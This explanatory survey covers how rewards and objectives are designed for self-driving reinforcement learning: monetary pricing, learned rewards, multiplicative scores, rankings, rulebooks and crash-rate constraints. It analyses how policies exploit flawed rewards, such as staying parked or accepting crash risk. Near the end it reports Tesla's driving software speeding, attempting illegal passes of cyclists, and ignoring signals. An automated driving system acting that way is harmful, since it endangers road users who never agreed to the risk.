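Avoiding one death is worth as much as saving about 628,000 hours, or 72 years, of travel time. A minute saved for one person is worth 36 cents, which justifies an extra risk of death of at most 1 in 38 million. Caltrans prices a gallon of petrol at $4.37, which is equivalent to 12 minutes of one person's time.

A designer can use these prices to check a choice of speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents at one per million hours of driving. If each accident kills one person, the expected loss from deaths is $13.70 per hour. Driving 10% faster saves a lone passenger about five and a half minutes on an hour-long trip, which is worth $1.98. Ignoring injuries, damage and fuel, the faster trip is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of death by less than about 14%.

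Injuries also need prices, which depend on their severity. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA, 2026) converts the injury codes in crash records to a medical severity scale when it calculates crash costs. A designer who wants to use such prices in a reward needs a simulator that predicts how severe the injuries in each crash would be.

Other outcomes have no obvious price. Knox and colleagues give the example of a passenger who is frightened because the car brakes later than expected, even though it stops safely. Surveys could measure this, but they are intrusive and rely on self-reports, so whether people book the service again may be a better guide. Breaking the law can lead to fines, time lost in court or even prison, but these penalties leave out the costs to other people. Prices can also overlap. If a collision penalty already includes repairs, a separate charge for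 repairs counts the same damage twice.

A money-based reward is unfair if its prices are unfair. It may also put a pedestrian at risk to save the passenger time. If a designer based the value of time on local wages, the car would take more risk to save a minute in a richer city, unless the value of a life rose as well. Still, the assumptions are visible, so someone who objects to valuing a life at 628,000 hours can propose a different number.

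### Learning weights from people

A program can also infer weights from recorded human drives. This method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, looks for a reward under which those drives score better than the alternatives. In the bend above, for example, a driver who usually corners at 12.6 m/s behaves as if k were 2.

Designers can also ask people to compare drives. Suppose someone prefers a 12-minute drive without hard braking to a 10-minute drive with three hard brakes. For that person, three hard brakes are worse than two minutes of delay, so each is worse than 40 seconds of delay. If the same person prefers the 10-minute drive to a 15-minute drive without hard braking, each hard brake is less bad than 100 seconds of delay. Designers can narrow this range by asking for more comparisons.

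People aren't perfectly consistent, so programs usually treat the answers as probabilities. A common formula for the chance that someone prefers drive A to drive B is

1/(1 + exp(G_B − G_A)),

where G_A and G_B are the returns of the two drives. If the returns are equal, the chance is 50%, and it approaches certainty as the difference grows. The program adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit the answers. A third method, *inverse reward design*, starts from the rewards that designers arrived at by trial and error in several versions of a task, and infers the objective they had in mind.

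Knox and colleagues note that these methods traditionally learn only the weights, so a designer still has to choose the terms. A neural network can learn the whole reward instead, but Han and colleagues warn that rewards inferred from human driving tend to be hard to interpret, and that good recordings can be expensive or unavailable. There is also no obvious way to check a learned reward without already knowing the right one. Knox and colleagues consider trusting a learned reward blindly unacceptable in driving, and recommend applying their checks to learned rewards too.

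Crashes are the hardest case for these methods because recordings of ordinary driving contain very few, and a person comparing two drives can hardly judge whether saving a minute is worth a risk of 1 in 38 million. The methods are therefore better suited to setting weights for comfort, following distance and speed in bends than the weight on a death.

Training a car to imitate human drivers can also hide a bad choice of weights. Jaeger and colleagues describe a 2023 reward by Lu and colleagues that penalised only collisions and leaving the road. In traffic that reacts to the car, standing still would have been the best policy. The car learned to drive only because it was also trained to imitate people, and because the simulator replayed recorded traffic that would run into a stationary car.

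### Reward code written by language models

Han and colleagues automated the trial and error. They gave a language model a description of the task and highway-env's source code, with the reward function removed, and asked it to write several candidate rewards. They trained a car on each one for 20,000 steps, then gave the model a written summary of results such as the collision rate, along with the best candidate so far. The model proposed changes, and they repeated the cycle. They started with GPT-4 but used Claude 3 Haiku for most of the work because it was cheaper and more effective.

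The first candidates did worse than highway-env's own reward, but after five rounds the generated rewards did better. In tests on 100 scenes in each of three traffic settings, cars trained on them had a 22% higher success rate on average. This result is more impressive because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for highway-env's reward, but that reward is simple and therefore easy to beat.

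One printed revision shows what such a model changes. The earlier version scored collisions, speed and lane position separately and used the lowest of the three as the reward, so a good speed couldn't make up for a bad lane position. The revised version adds them up:

reward = 0.6 × collision score + 0.2 × speed score + 0.2 × lane score.

The collision score is 1 for every second without a crash. After weighting, a car that doesn't crash gets 24 points from this term over 40 seconds, while the speed term can add at most 8. The speed score is also flat across a range of speeds, whereas highway-env's own reward keeps rising up to 30 m/s. Some of the gain in safety may therefore come from a weaker incentive to drive fast. The test of success counted only collisions, so it couldn't show whether the car lost time.

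The method has the same weakness as manual tuning. It finds rewards that do well on whatever the researchers measure, and it can search through many more of them.

### Weights that change with the situation

With fixed weights, the importance of a minute, a jolt or a litre of fuel never changes. Knox and colleagues note that fuel prices change often and that driving culture differs between regions. A designer can supply such conditions to the policy as inputs and change the weights to match. In their friction study, Selvaraj and colleagues raise the weight of whichever term is outside its ideal range.

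Varying the weights with driving conditions is risky because a car may be able to influence those conditions. If a designer lowers the weight of comfort in dense traffic, a car that gains from braking hard has an incentive to stay there. Weights that depend on the weather, the region or the price of electricity don't have this problem, because the car can't change those factors.

Gigaflow, the self-play system of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, varies the weights at random during training and gives them to the policy as inputs. One network learns many styles of driving, but the designer still has to choose the weights after training, before the car drives. Jaeger and colleagues argue that learning all of those styles may take more training. They report that Gigaflow needed a trillion samples to reach 93.8 points on a test where their own best version reached 93.1 with a billion. The comparison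 exaggerates the difference, since Gigaflow's total counts every car in the scene separately and its simulator runs much faster. The total computing needed was similar.

### Multiplying instead of adding

When a reward is a sum of terms, a large enough gain on one term makes up for any loss on another. Suppose a drive gets one score from 0 to 1 for progress and another for safety. If the reward is their average, a car that completes its route but hits a cyclist scores 0.5, the same as a car that never sets off. If the reward is their product, the collision reduces it to 0, however much progress the car makes.

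Multiplying the terms also has a weakness, because a parked car then scores 0, the same as a car that crashes. A car that succeeds on one trip in a hundred and crashes on the other 99 therefore scores higher on average than one that stays parked. Multiplication prevents the car from trading safety for progress within a drive, but not across drives. The car can still have an incentive to accept a small chance of scoring 0 in exchange for a better score the rest of the time.

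### CaRL: one reward for completing the route

Jaeger and colleagues built a car, also called CaRL, that earns points only for completing its route. Its reward at each step is

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T.

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes in that step. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that falls below 1 when the car breaks a soft rule, such as the speed limit. A collision or another major violation ends the drive. T is 1 if the drive ends with a collision or a red-light violation, and 0 otherwise.

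A car can collect at most 100 points, so waiting at green lights earns nothing. The researchers keep the comfort factor above zero, because an untrained car can't avoid jolts and would otherwise receive no reward to learn from. They also keep T small so that the car doesn't learn from early crashes to stay parked.

The formula still allows several trade-offs:

- A crash halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49, while a parked car scores 0. The car loses the rest of the route but keeps what it has earned, so the reward fails the crash-halfway test. With 1% of the route left, a crash loses only 2 points.
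- Breaking a soft rule with a factor of 0.5 halves the points for each metre. It raises the points per second only if the car more than doubles its speed.
- Time has no price of its own. Jaeger and colleagues rely on the discount factor to make the car hurry.

Discounting can make the car accept a high risk of crashing. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99, the car makes ten decisions a second, and it drives at 10 m/s on a 1 km route. The discounted value of driving on is about 10 points. Waiting five seconds for a safer gap reduces this to about 6, so pulling out at once scores better as long as the chance of an immediate crash is below 36%.

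The benefit of the simple reward appeared when the researchers increased the mini-batch size. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the driving scores across five training runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

Each reward scored about the same at its better setting, and the four-point difference is small compared with the variation between runs. But large mini-batches make it practical to collect data on many simulators at once. The team increased the training data from 10 million samples to 300 million, equivalent to almost a year of continuous driving, and the driving score rose from 31 to 64. The longer training took one week on a single server with eight graphics processors.

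The test used 36 CARLA routes of 1 to 2 km, each with 5 to 21 staged hazards. Roach scored 22 with its original training settings, and the rebuilt Think2Drive scored 7. PDM-Lite, a program of hand-written rules, scored 73, but it had advance information about the type of hazard. CaRL averaged 16.4 km/h, compared with 12.5 for PDM-Lite. CaRL's large lead over Roach comes from 30 times more training as well as a different reward, so the table above is better evidence about the reward.

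The results have other limitations. The simulator supplied the exact positions of other road users, training and testing used the same towns, and the comfort limits were loose enough that the ride might be unpleasant in a real car. The two main failures were missing motorway exits and being hit from behind by cars that ran a red light.

### The NAVSIM driving score

A multiplied score can also be used to judge driving software. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a test in which a program sees a recorded traffic scene and plans the next four seconds. Its score for each scene is

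NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C)/12.

- NC (no collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road, and 1 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress) is the car's progress as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely achieve, up to a maximum of 1.
- TTC is 0 if the time to collision ever falls below a threshold, and 1 otherwise.
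- C (comfort) depends on whether acceleration and jerk stay within set limits.

| What the car does | Score |
|---|---|
| Full progress, safe and comfortable | 1 |
| Full progress, but uncomfortable | 0.83 |
| Half the progress, safe and comfortable | 0.79 |
| Full progress with a near miss | 0.58 |
| Standing still, safe and comfortable | 0.58 |
| Hitting a static object | at most 0.5 |
| Hitting a road user or leaving the road | 0 |

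Within a scene, progress can't make up for hitting a road user, and a near miss at full progress scores no better than standing still. An uncomfortable maneuver raises the score if it adds more than 40 percentage points of progress. Once the time to collision is below the threshold, getting closer doesn't lower the score further unless the car crashes.

The score is an average across scenes, so progress in some scenes can make up for collisions in others. A cautious planner that achieves 80% of the possible progress scores 0.917 in every scene. A bold one that achieves 100% scores 1 in each scene, or 0 if it crashes, so its average is higher as long as it crashes in fewer than one scene in twelve. At four seconds a scene, that threshold is one crash per 48 seconds of driving.

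*NAVSIM* reports that the top three entries in its 2024 competition stayed in the same order when progress, time to collision and comfort had equal weights. This is some evidence that the ranking of finished planners isn't sensitive to the weights, but it doesn't show that planners trained with different weights would drive the same way.

The second version, as *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives it, multiplies by two more factors, for driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. It also adds lane keeping and a further comfort term to the average:

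(5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·C + 2·EC)/16.

Running a red light can now reduce the score to zero. But progress makes up only 5/16 of the average, down from 5/12, so a car that stands still safely and comfortably in its lane scores 0.69. The bold planner now has to crash in fewer than one scene in sixteen to come out ahead.

In the original version, human drivers score about 95 out of 100, and the planner in *Driving on Registers* (2026) reached 94.6. These similar scores don't show that the planner is as safe as a person. *S2Planner* (2026) stresses that the other vehicles follow their recorded paths and that the program plans only once, so the score doesn't measure how well a planner handles long drives in which traffic reacts.

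Researchers also use such scores in training. *DriveDPO* (2025) used the NAVSIM score to test a planner trained on safety preferences, and *FlowR2A* (2026) uses it to construct the reward itself. Jaeger and colleagues had already tried something similar with the score of nuPlan, a simulator that replays real traffic. NAVSIM's score is a faster reimplementation of nuPlan's. They first trained CaRL in nuPlan on its usual reward plus a small bonus for every step without a major violation. They added the bonus because each simulation lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early. CaRL scored 90.6 in traffic that reacts to the car. Then, instead of multiplying by the penalties for time to collision, speeding and discomfort, they added those terms to route completion, using nuPlan's weights of 5 for route completion, 5 for time to collision, 4 for the speed limit and 2 for comfort.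 With this change and twice as much training, the score rose to 93.1, above the best rule-based planner's 92.1.

In CARLA, the added terms made the driving worse. A car that stands still earns the full reward for everything except the route, which is 11 of the 16 parts of the total, and training got stuck on that behavior. In nuPlan, each car starts at the speed of the human driver in the recording and may be hit from behind if it stops, so training soon moved past standing still. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the added terms only when the aim is a high nuPlan score.

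## Priorities, constraints and sets of policies

Even carefully chosen weights can miss a good policy. Suppose training could produce only three policies, with these scores from 0 to 1:

| Policy | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Timid | 0 | 1 |

A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy is better on one objective without being worse on another, so all three qualify. If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the bold policy scores w, the timid one 1 − w and the moderate one 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no weights select the moderate policy. A designer who gradually raises the weight on safety will see the car switch directly from the bold policy to the timid one.

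If the moderate policy scored 0.6 on both objectives, it would win whenever w was between 0.4 and 0.6. On a graph of safety against speed, a weighted sum can select a policy that lies beyond the line joining its neighbours, but not one that lies in a dent behind that line. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook, therefore calls weighted sums problematic when the graph's shape is not known in advance. In *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026), trying many weights on a dented graph produced only the two end points, while three other kinds of formula produced points between them.

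Taking the lower of the two scores, or multiplying them, would select the moderate policy. But such formulas are harder to learn from when they apply to the totals for a whole drive, because most learning algorithms need a reward that adds up step by step. Suppose a car scores 1 for speed and 0 for safety in one second, and the reverse in the next. Both totals are 1, so the lower total is 1, but adding up the lower score from each second gives 0.

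### Tossing a coin between policies

Suppose a coin toss before each drive decides whether the car uses the bold or the timid policy. Its average scores are 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for safety, both higher than the moderate policy's. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the return of a random mixture of policies is the weighted average of their returns. If the designer allows mixing, the dent disappears and the moderate policy is no longer Pareto-optimal.

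*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a designer with K objectives, each measured as a long-run average cost, needs to mix at most K deterministic policies. This holds for any formula that combines the average costs, as long as lowering one of them always counts as an improvement.

The average doesn't show how safe each drive is. Half the passengers would ride in a car that scores 0 for safety, and people in its path would also be at risk. Averages are useful for counting crashes across a whole fleet, but a designer who wants every drive to score at least 0.4 for safety still needs the moderate policy.

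### Ranking the objectives, with some slack

A designer can rank the objectives instead of weighting them. Under a strict ranking, the car compares actions on safety and considers speed only to break ties. Ties are rare when a neural network estimates risk to many decimal places, so speed would hardly ever affect the choice. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) loosens the ranking by treating nearly equal actions as tied.

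Each objective has its own trained network, which estimates the future return of every action on that objective alone. At each decision, the car keeps the actions whose safety estimate is within a set slack of the best one. From those, it keeps the actions within the slack for the next objective, and so on down the ranking. If several actions remain, it picks one at random.

In an invented example for the car behind the lorry, a collision scores −1, so the safety estimate is roughly minus the chance of a crash. The slack is 0.005 for safety and zero for speed.

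| Action | Safety estimate | Passes the safety test | Speed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | −0.001 | yes | 25 |
| Slow down | −0.002 | yes | 22 |
| Change lane to the left | −0.004 | yes | 29 |
| Speed up | −0.050 | no | not considered |

The car changes lane. With no slack, it would stay behind the lorry. It would also stay there if the lane change had a safety estimate of −0.007, however much time the change saved.

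An older version of the method treated every action above a fixed score as good enough. Li and Czarnecki found this too sensitive to errors in the networks. With a threshold of −0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, for example, an error of more than about 0.005 could bias the result. Measuring the slack from the best available action avoids this problem and gives a guarantee. On each objective, the return falls short of the best that the higher-ranked objectives allow by at most

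slack/(1 − γ).

The guarantee is weak because the slack allowed at each decision can accumulate. With γ = 0.99, a slack of 0.005 allows a total shortfall of 0.5, so half a percentage point of extra risk per decision could, in the worst case, add up to a 50% chance of a crash. Limiting the total to one in a million would require a slack of one in 100 million. Networks can't estimate risk that precisely, and Li and Czarnecki describe the learned estimates as very inaccurate.

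The simulated car learned to drive on multi-lane roads and through intersections, and to yield and change lanes according to traffic rules. A policy trained at a four-way intersection drove equally well on a ring road without further training. Giving the network separate estimates of the danger from each nearby vehicle reduced the training it needed. The transfer to the ring road is good evidence that what the car learned wasn't specific to one road layout, but it doesn't show how well the thresholds balance safety against speed.

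Using separate networks also lets a designer replace any of them with hand-written rules. It can help the car learn a lower-ranked objective, such as a traffic rule. While learning, the car tries only actions that passed the safety test, so it is more likely to reach the intersection where the rule applies.

*Navigation In Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets the threshold as a share of the best action's safety score. This reduces how far an action may fall below the best score when even the best action is dangerous, but it works only if the scores are positive. If the best score is −0.1 and the share is 0.9, an action needs a score of at least −0.09 to pass, so even the best action fails.

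### The parked car again

If even the smallest reduction in risk takes priority over any amount of progress, the car stays parked, because driving always adds some risk. Allowing some slack, meaning a small increase in risk in exchange for progress, solves this only if the designer allows enough. At the human rate of about one fatal accident per million hours, a car that makes ten decisions a second has about a 1 in 36 billion chance of a fatal accident per decision. If the slack is smaller than that, a car that drives as safely as a person would never set off.

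The designer therefore still has to decide how much risk is acceptable when using a ranking. Ranking also treats risk oddly, because added risk doesn't count at all within the slack, and no benefit can justify it beyond that. A car would use all the permitted risk to arrive one second sooner, but wouldn't slightly exceed that amount to save an hour.

### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), then at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv, describe a ranking of rules that can leave some priorities unspecified in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. A *rule* is a formula that measures how badly a drive breaks some requirement, with 0 for full compliance. A speed-limit rule, for instance, can measure the time spent above 45 km/h, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. A rule against hurting people can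 measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

A *rulebook* is a set of rules, some of which rank above others. One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more severely, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. Censi and colleagues give the example of a car that finds an obstacle in its lane and has four options.

| Option | Blocked | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Path length |
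|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Stop behind it | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| B. Squeeze past within the lane | no | no | yes | second shortest |
| C. Swing out | no | yes | no | second longest |
| D. Swing out further | no | yes | no | longest |

The rulebook ranks not getting blocked highest and keeping the path short lowest. Lane keeping and clearance from the obstacle are in between, with neither ranked above the other. Every way of passing therefore beats stopping, and C beats D because it is shorter. The rulebook doesn't rank B against C or D, so the software may choose either B or C. If the designer later ranks lane keeping above clearance, B wins. If clearance is ranked higher, C wins.

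*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that leaving two rules unranked is different from giving them equal rank. Censi and colleagues let a designer merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, so a rulebook can use weights where a trade-off is acceptable and strict priorities elsewhere.

In the obstacle example, the top rule penalises being blocked, so the car doesn't stay parked. If the top rule instead measures collisions on the predicted path, a safe drive and a parked car both score 0 and are ranked by progress. If it measures the chance of a collision, the parked car nearly always ranks higher. Leaving the order of the lower rules open doesn't help, so a rulebook gets the car moving by treating small risks as zero.

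A strict ranking can also have unwelcome results in a crash. Censi and colleagues consider a car that must hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook puts avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the object. That choice is sensible, but under the same ranking the car would avoid a slight bump that was its own fault even if the alternative was a collision that someone else caused, however harmful.

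Using a rulebook as a reward can turn the ranking back into weights. *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2024) gives each level of the rulebook a coefficient between 0 and 1, higher for more important levels. It also lowers a rule's coefficient when the situation justifies an exception. But if one level has a coefficient of 1 and the next has 0.5, two points on the lower level cancel one on the higher, so the priority is no longer strict.

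*ScenicRules* (2026) keeps the ranking but simplifies it by sorting rules into groups, such as safety, road compliance, predictability to other road users and passenger comfort. Its algorithm starts with a default order, then swaps group priorities to better match people's preferences between recorded paths.

### Choosing a crash rate instead of a penalty

A designer may find it easier to state an acceptable crash rate than the size of a crash penalty. Constrained reinforcement learning takes such a limit directly:

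maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Here π is the policy, J_R its expected return for progress, J_C its expected number of collisions per drive, and d the limit. The usual way to solve this is to combine the two parts into one formula, the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

For a fixed value of the *multiplier* λ, the term λd is the same for every policy. The car therefore learns to maximise J_R − λJ_C, which is an ordinary reward with a crash penalty of λ. The difference is that the algorithm adjusts the penalty during training:

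new λ = λ + η(J_C − d), or zero if the result is negative,

where η sets the size of the adjustments. The penalty grows while the car crashes too often and shrinks while it crashes less often than the limit allows.

An exercise in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, compares a policy with a return of 90 and a cost of 12 with one that has a return of 70 and a cost of 5. The limit on cost is 8. Without a penalty the higher return wins, although only the cheaper policy meets the limit. With a penalty, the two are equal when

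90 − 12λ = 70 − 5λ,

which gives λ = 2.86. Below this value the algorithm prefers the costly policy and λ rises. Above it the algorithm prefers the cheap policy and λ falls. If no other policies exist, training can switch back and forth between these two indefinitely. Using the costly policy on three drives in seven would meet the limit exactly on average, with a return of 78.6.

Constrained learning of this kind misses the same policies as a weighted sum, since every value of λ is a set of weights. If the designer in the opening example required a safety score of at least 0.4, the moderate policy would meet the limit, but training would switch between the bold and timid policies.

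### What the multiplier reveals

*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) explains how to read the final multiplier. Zero means the limit makes no difference, because the car would be safe enough without it. A finite, nonzero value means the car is at the limit, and an infinite value means it can't meet the limit.

A finite multiplier also measures how much return the car gives up to avoid one more crash. Suppose that reducing a fleet's crashes from two to one per million kilometres adds 1,000 hours of travel over that distance. At Caltrans's value of $21.80 per hour, avoiding that crash costs $21,800 in time. If the average crash does more harm than that, the limit should be stricter. Setting a crash rate therefore determines the crash penalty, and vice versa. The advantage of setting the crash rate is that the designer can compare it with human driving.

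A parked car meets any crash limit, but the multiplier λ can get it moving again. If an unskilled car crashes too often, λ rises until the car stays parked. It then has no crashes, so λ falls until driving is worthwhile. Adjusting λ this way automates the rising penalty that Knox and colleagues suggested, but it could still be slow for strict limits. If the limit is one crash per 800,000 km, the algorithm has to simulate several times that distance to determine whether the car meets the limit.

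The multiplier also reacts only after crashes have happened, so the car can break the limit many times during training, which is tolerable in a simulator. The limit applies to the average, which is a more lasting weakness. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a single multiplier bounds the total cost of a drive rather than the risk in each situation. A car could therefore take all of its permitted risk at one blind junction.

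*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes two remedies. One makes λ depend on the situation, so the penalty can be higher at the junction. The other adds a safety layer, like the one tested in racing, which picks the closest action that meets the limit. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) combines a multiplier with a correction step for driving through intersections. Correcting a very unsafe action can take hundreds of small changes and still fail, so the method first uses the multiplier to find a nearly safe action.

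*CRLLK* (2025) applies constrained learning to keeping a car in its lane. It sets limits on lane deviation and collisions, and the algorithm learns a multiplier for each. The study tests the method in simulation and in the real world, and reports that the car travelled further than with traditional approaches, stayed closer to the lane and avoided more collisions. A car that crashes less will usually travel further, so the improvements in distance and collisions aren't independent. The designer still has to choose the limits and three learning rates.

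### Learning many trade-offs at once

Weights and limits both have to be set before training. Another approach is to learn a range of policies and choose between them afterwards, as in the electric truck study. Pathare and colleagues use an algorithm called GPI-LS to decide which weights to train on.

GPI-LS looks for *corner weights*, the weights at which the best policy found so far changes from one to another. If the only policies are the bold and timid ones, the corner is at equal weights, where both score 0.5. A new policy with 0.6 on both objectives would raise the best score most at that corner. The algorithm estimates the possible gain at each corner, trains on the weights with the largest estimated gain, and repeats. The truck study began with safety alone and ran for 100 rounds of 10,000 steps each. About half the drives in each round used earlier weights to keep the network from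 forgetting what it had learned.

This search is efficient, but it looks only for policies that are best under some set of weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) distinguishes these policies, known as the *convex hull*, from the full set of Pareto-optimal ones. GPI-LS therefore does not search for the moderate policy in the opening example.

The danger of an adjustable policy is that somebody can turn safety down. Pathare and colleagues limit this with a filter that removes unsafe lane changes from the truck's options, whatever the weights are. A lane change takes four seconds, and a truck 2.5 metres wide would straddle both lanes for about three of them. The filter therefore checks the gap to the vehicle ahead in the old lane until the truck has left that lane. If the truck is closing on that vehicle at 5 m/s, for example, the gap will shrink by about 18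 metres before the truck leaves the old lane. In the new lane, the filter checks the gap to the vehicle behind, and the gap to the vehicle ahead both when the truck enters the lane and at the end of the manoeuvre.

The filter was tested by retraining the truck without it in medium traffic, with 500,000 steps for each version. The version without the filter produced fewer collision-free policies, and those that usually reached the destination had higher costs. The filtered version also found more collision-free policies than an existing version of GPI-LS that uses a different learning algorithm. These results are reasonable evidence that the filter helps, but a policy counted as collision-free if it avoided collisions in only five drives. The filter also assumes that other vehicles keep their current speeds, so a lane change it approves can still be dangerous if a car brakes suddenly.

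### Learning the objectives from comparisons

Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also train one adjustable policy, but without a predefined reward function. As in other methods that learn from comparisons, a teacher picks the better of two short driving segments, but here the teacher judges them under a given set of weights, and the program learns a separate reward for each objective.

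They tested this on a three-lane highway with objectives for speed, driving in the right-hand lane and avoiding collisions. Over five training runs, their method outperformed one that had the true reward, both on average across different weights and in the range of trade-offs it covered.

The teacher in that experiment was a program that calculated its answers from the true reward, so they can't have contained anything the true reward lacked. The more likely explanation for the result is that the learned reward was easier to train on, since the method with the true reward improved at first, then got much worse and recovered slowly.

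The study also doesn't show that people could do the teacher's job. With the settings given in the paper, each round requires 3,000 answers, because 300 pairs are each compared under ten sets of weights. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need more than eight hours. It is also hard to imagine what driving would be like if speed deserved exactly 70% of the weight.

### Self-play with different priorities

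Gigaflow gives each car its own randomly varied weights, which offers a choice of driving styles and also means that cautious cars meet reckless ones during training. *Pictura* (2026), a similar simulator, also gives each car information about its own vehicle dynamics.

This variety seems to matter for safety. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained cars by self-play with fixed rewards for 100 billion steps, then compared how often they caused collisions among copies of themselves and among cars controlled by a standard car-following formula. More training didn't close the gap, which was wider with a more complicated reward. The paper describes Gigaflow's varied weights as a highly effective solution, but one that requires the designer to search for the right range of weights instead of the right reward. Gigaflow's training also took ten days.

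Sisask and colleagues found that changing the weights changed their Tartu cars' behaviour as intended, although the cars didn't drive as well as Gigaflow's. A designer who wants a much more cautious car than any in training can't simply raise the weight further, because the network wasn't trained on values that high.

### When 0.23% of driving is Pareto-optimal

Most of this research uses simulations, but Elayan and Kontar (2026), in *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving*, looked for Pareto-optimal driving in recordings of automated cars in Washington, D.C. Some of the cars were turning left at four city intersections, and others were driving along half a kilometre of freeway. They scored every time step from 0 to 1 for safety, efficiency and interaction, and called a step Pareto-optimal if no other step was at least as good on all three and better on at least one.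 Only 43 steps, or 0.23%, were Pareto-optimal.

| Average score | Safety | Efficiency | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto-optimal steps | 0.920 | 0.944 | 0.756 |
| All other steps | 0.760 | 0.798 | 0.502 |

They conclude that automated cars rarely do well on all three objectives at once, and that interaction has the most room for improvement. But a low percentage is what anyone should expect from this method. The figures imply about 18,700 steps in total. If the scores were three independent random numbers, the expected count of Pareto-optimal steps would be roughly

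½(ln n + 0.58)² + 0.8,

where n is the number of steps. That gives 55, or 0.29%. With ten times as many steps, it would give 82, or 0.04%. The percentage therefore falls as the recording gets longer, even if the driving stays the same.

The researchers also compare moments rather than policies. A car in the middle of a left turn may score worse than one on a clear road, but it couldn't have matched that score by driving differently. To show that it drove badly, the researchers would have to compare its driving with other ways of making the same turn.

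The scores don't quite match their names. Efficiency is the average of the distance to the vehicle ahead (shorter is better) and a measure of how well the car avoids passing sudden speed changes on to the vehicle behind. It doesn't include speed or travel time, so a car moving slowly in bumper-to-bumper traffic can score higher than one driving at 100 km/h with a safe gap. Interaction is the average of jerk and braking, which most researchers would call comfort. Each measure is scaled between its lowest and highest values, so one extreme reading can shift all the other scores. When there was no vehicle ahead or behind, the researchers filled in the missing values from similar time steps.

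Elayan and Kontar acknowledge that the recordings cover only left turns and mostly single-lane freeway driving. They suggest using their results as a reward for training cars. The current efficiency score would then reward cars for following closely, even if that got no one to their destination sooner.

### Selectable driving styles in production cars

Some drivers can already choose how assertively their car drives. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise, has profiles called Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. According to TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving'*, these fixed profiles replaced a setting that let drivers limit how far over the speed limit the car would go. Tesla removed that setting in July 2026, according to SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding*.

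These reports don't explain how the profiles work. They could be speed caps, thresholds in hand-written rules, separately trained networks, or reward weights that a learned policy takes as an input. The profiles show that a manufacturer offers a choice of driving styles, but not that it uses any of the methods above.

In August 2026, police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla travelling at 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver blamed the software, but the police replied that drivers remain legally responsible when they use such systems. TechRadar also describes a journalist who got a speeding ticket when his car reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, even though he had selected the Standard setting. Driving at 78 km/h instead of 50 km/h saves 26 seconds per kilometre. But if the car takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², an obstacle it could just avoid from 50 km/h is one it would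 hit at 72 km/h from 78 km/h.

Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* that a Belgian road-safety group found the system broke the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones where the group tested it around Brussels, and tried to pass cyclists illegally. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation covering 2.88 million Teslas after reports of crashes in which the system had ignored traffic signs or signals, according to *Tesla vuelve a las andadas y añade el modo Mad Max*, a post on the Spanish news-sharing site Menéame. That investigation concerns the whole system, so it isn't evidence that a particular profile is dangerous. Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that NHTSA is also reviewing a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis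 speed in active school zones. The agency estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected.

### Who should set the trade-off?

Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulations set the priorities between conflicting rules, after public debate, and let developers decide what the regulations leave open. The case for this is strongest when one person gains from a choice and another bears the risk, as when a passenger saves time by choosing a faster driving style that may endanger a cyclist who never agreed to it. Manufacturers also have a conflict of interest, since many drivers, according to TechRadar, get frustrated with cars that keep strictly to the speed limit.

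Other trade-offs mainly affect the people who make them. A passenger can reasonably decide whether a smoother ride is worth arriving two minutes later, and a haulage company can weigh wages against electricity costs. With the methods in this section, a regulator could set the crash limit and the rules that no setting may override, and the passenger could adjust the weights on comfort and time within those limits.

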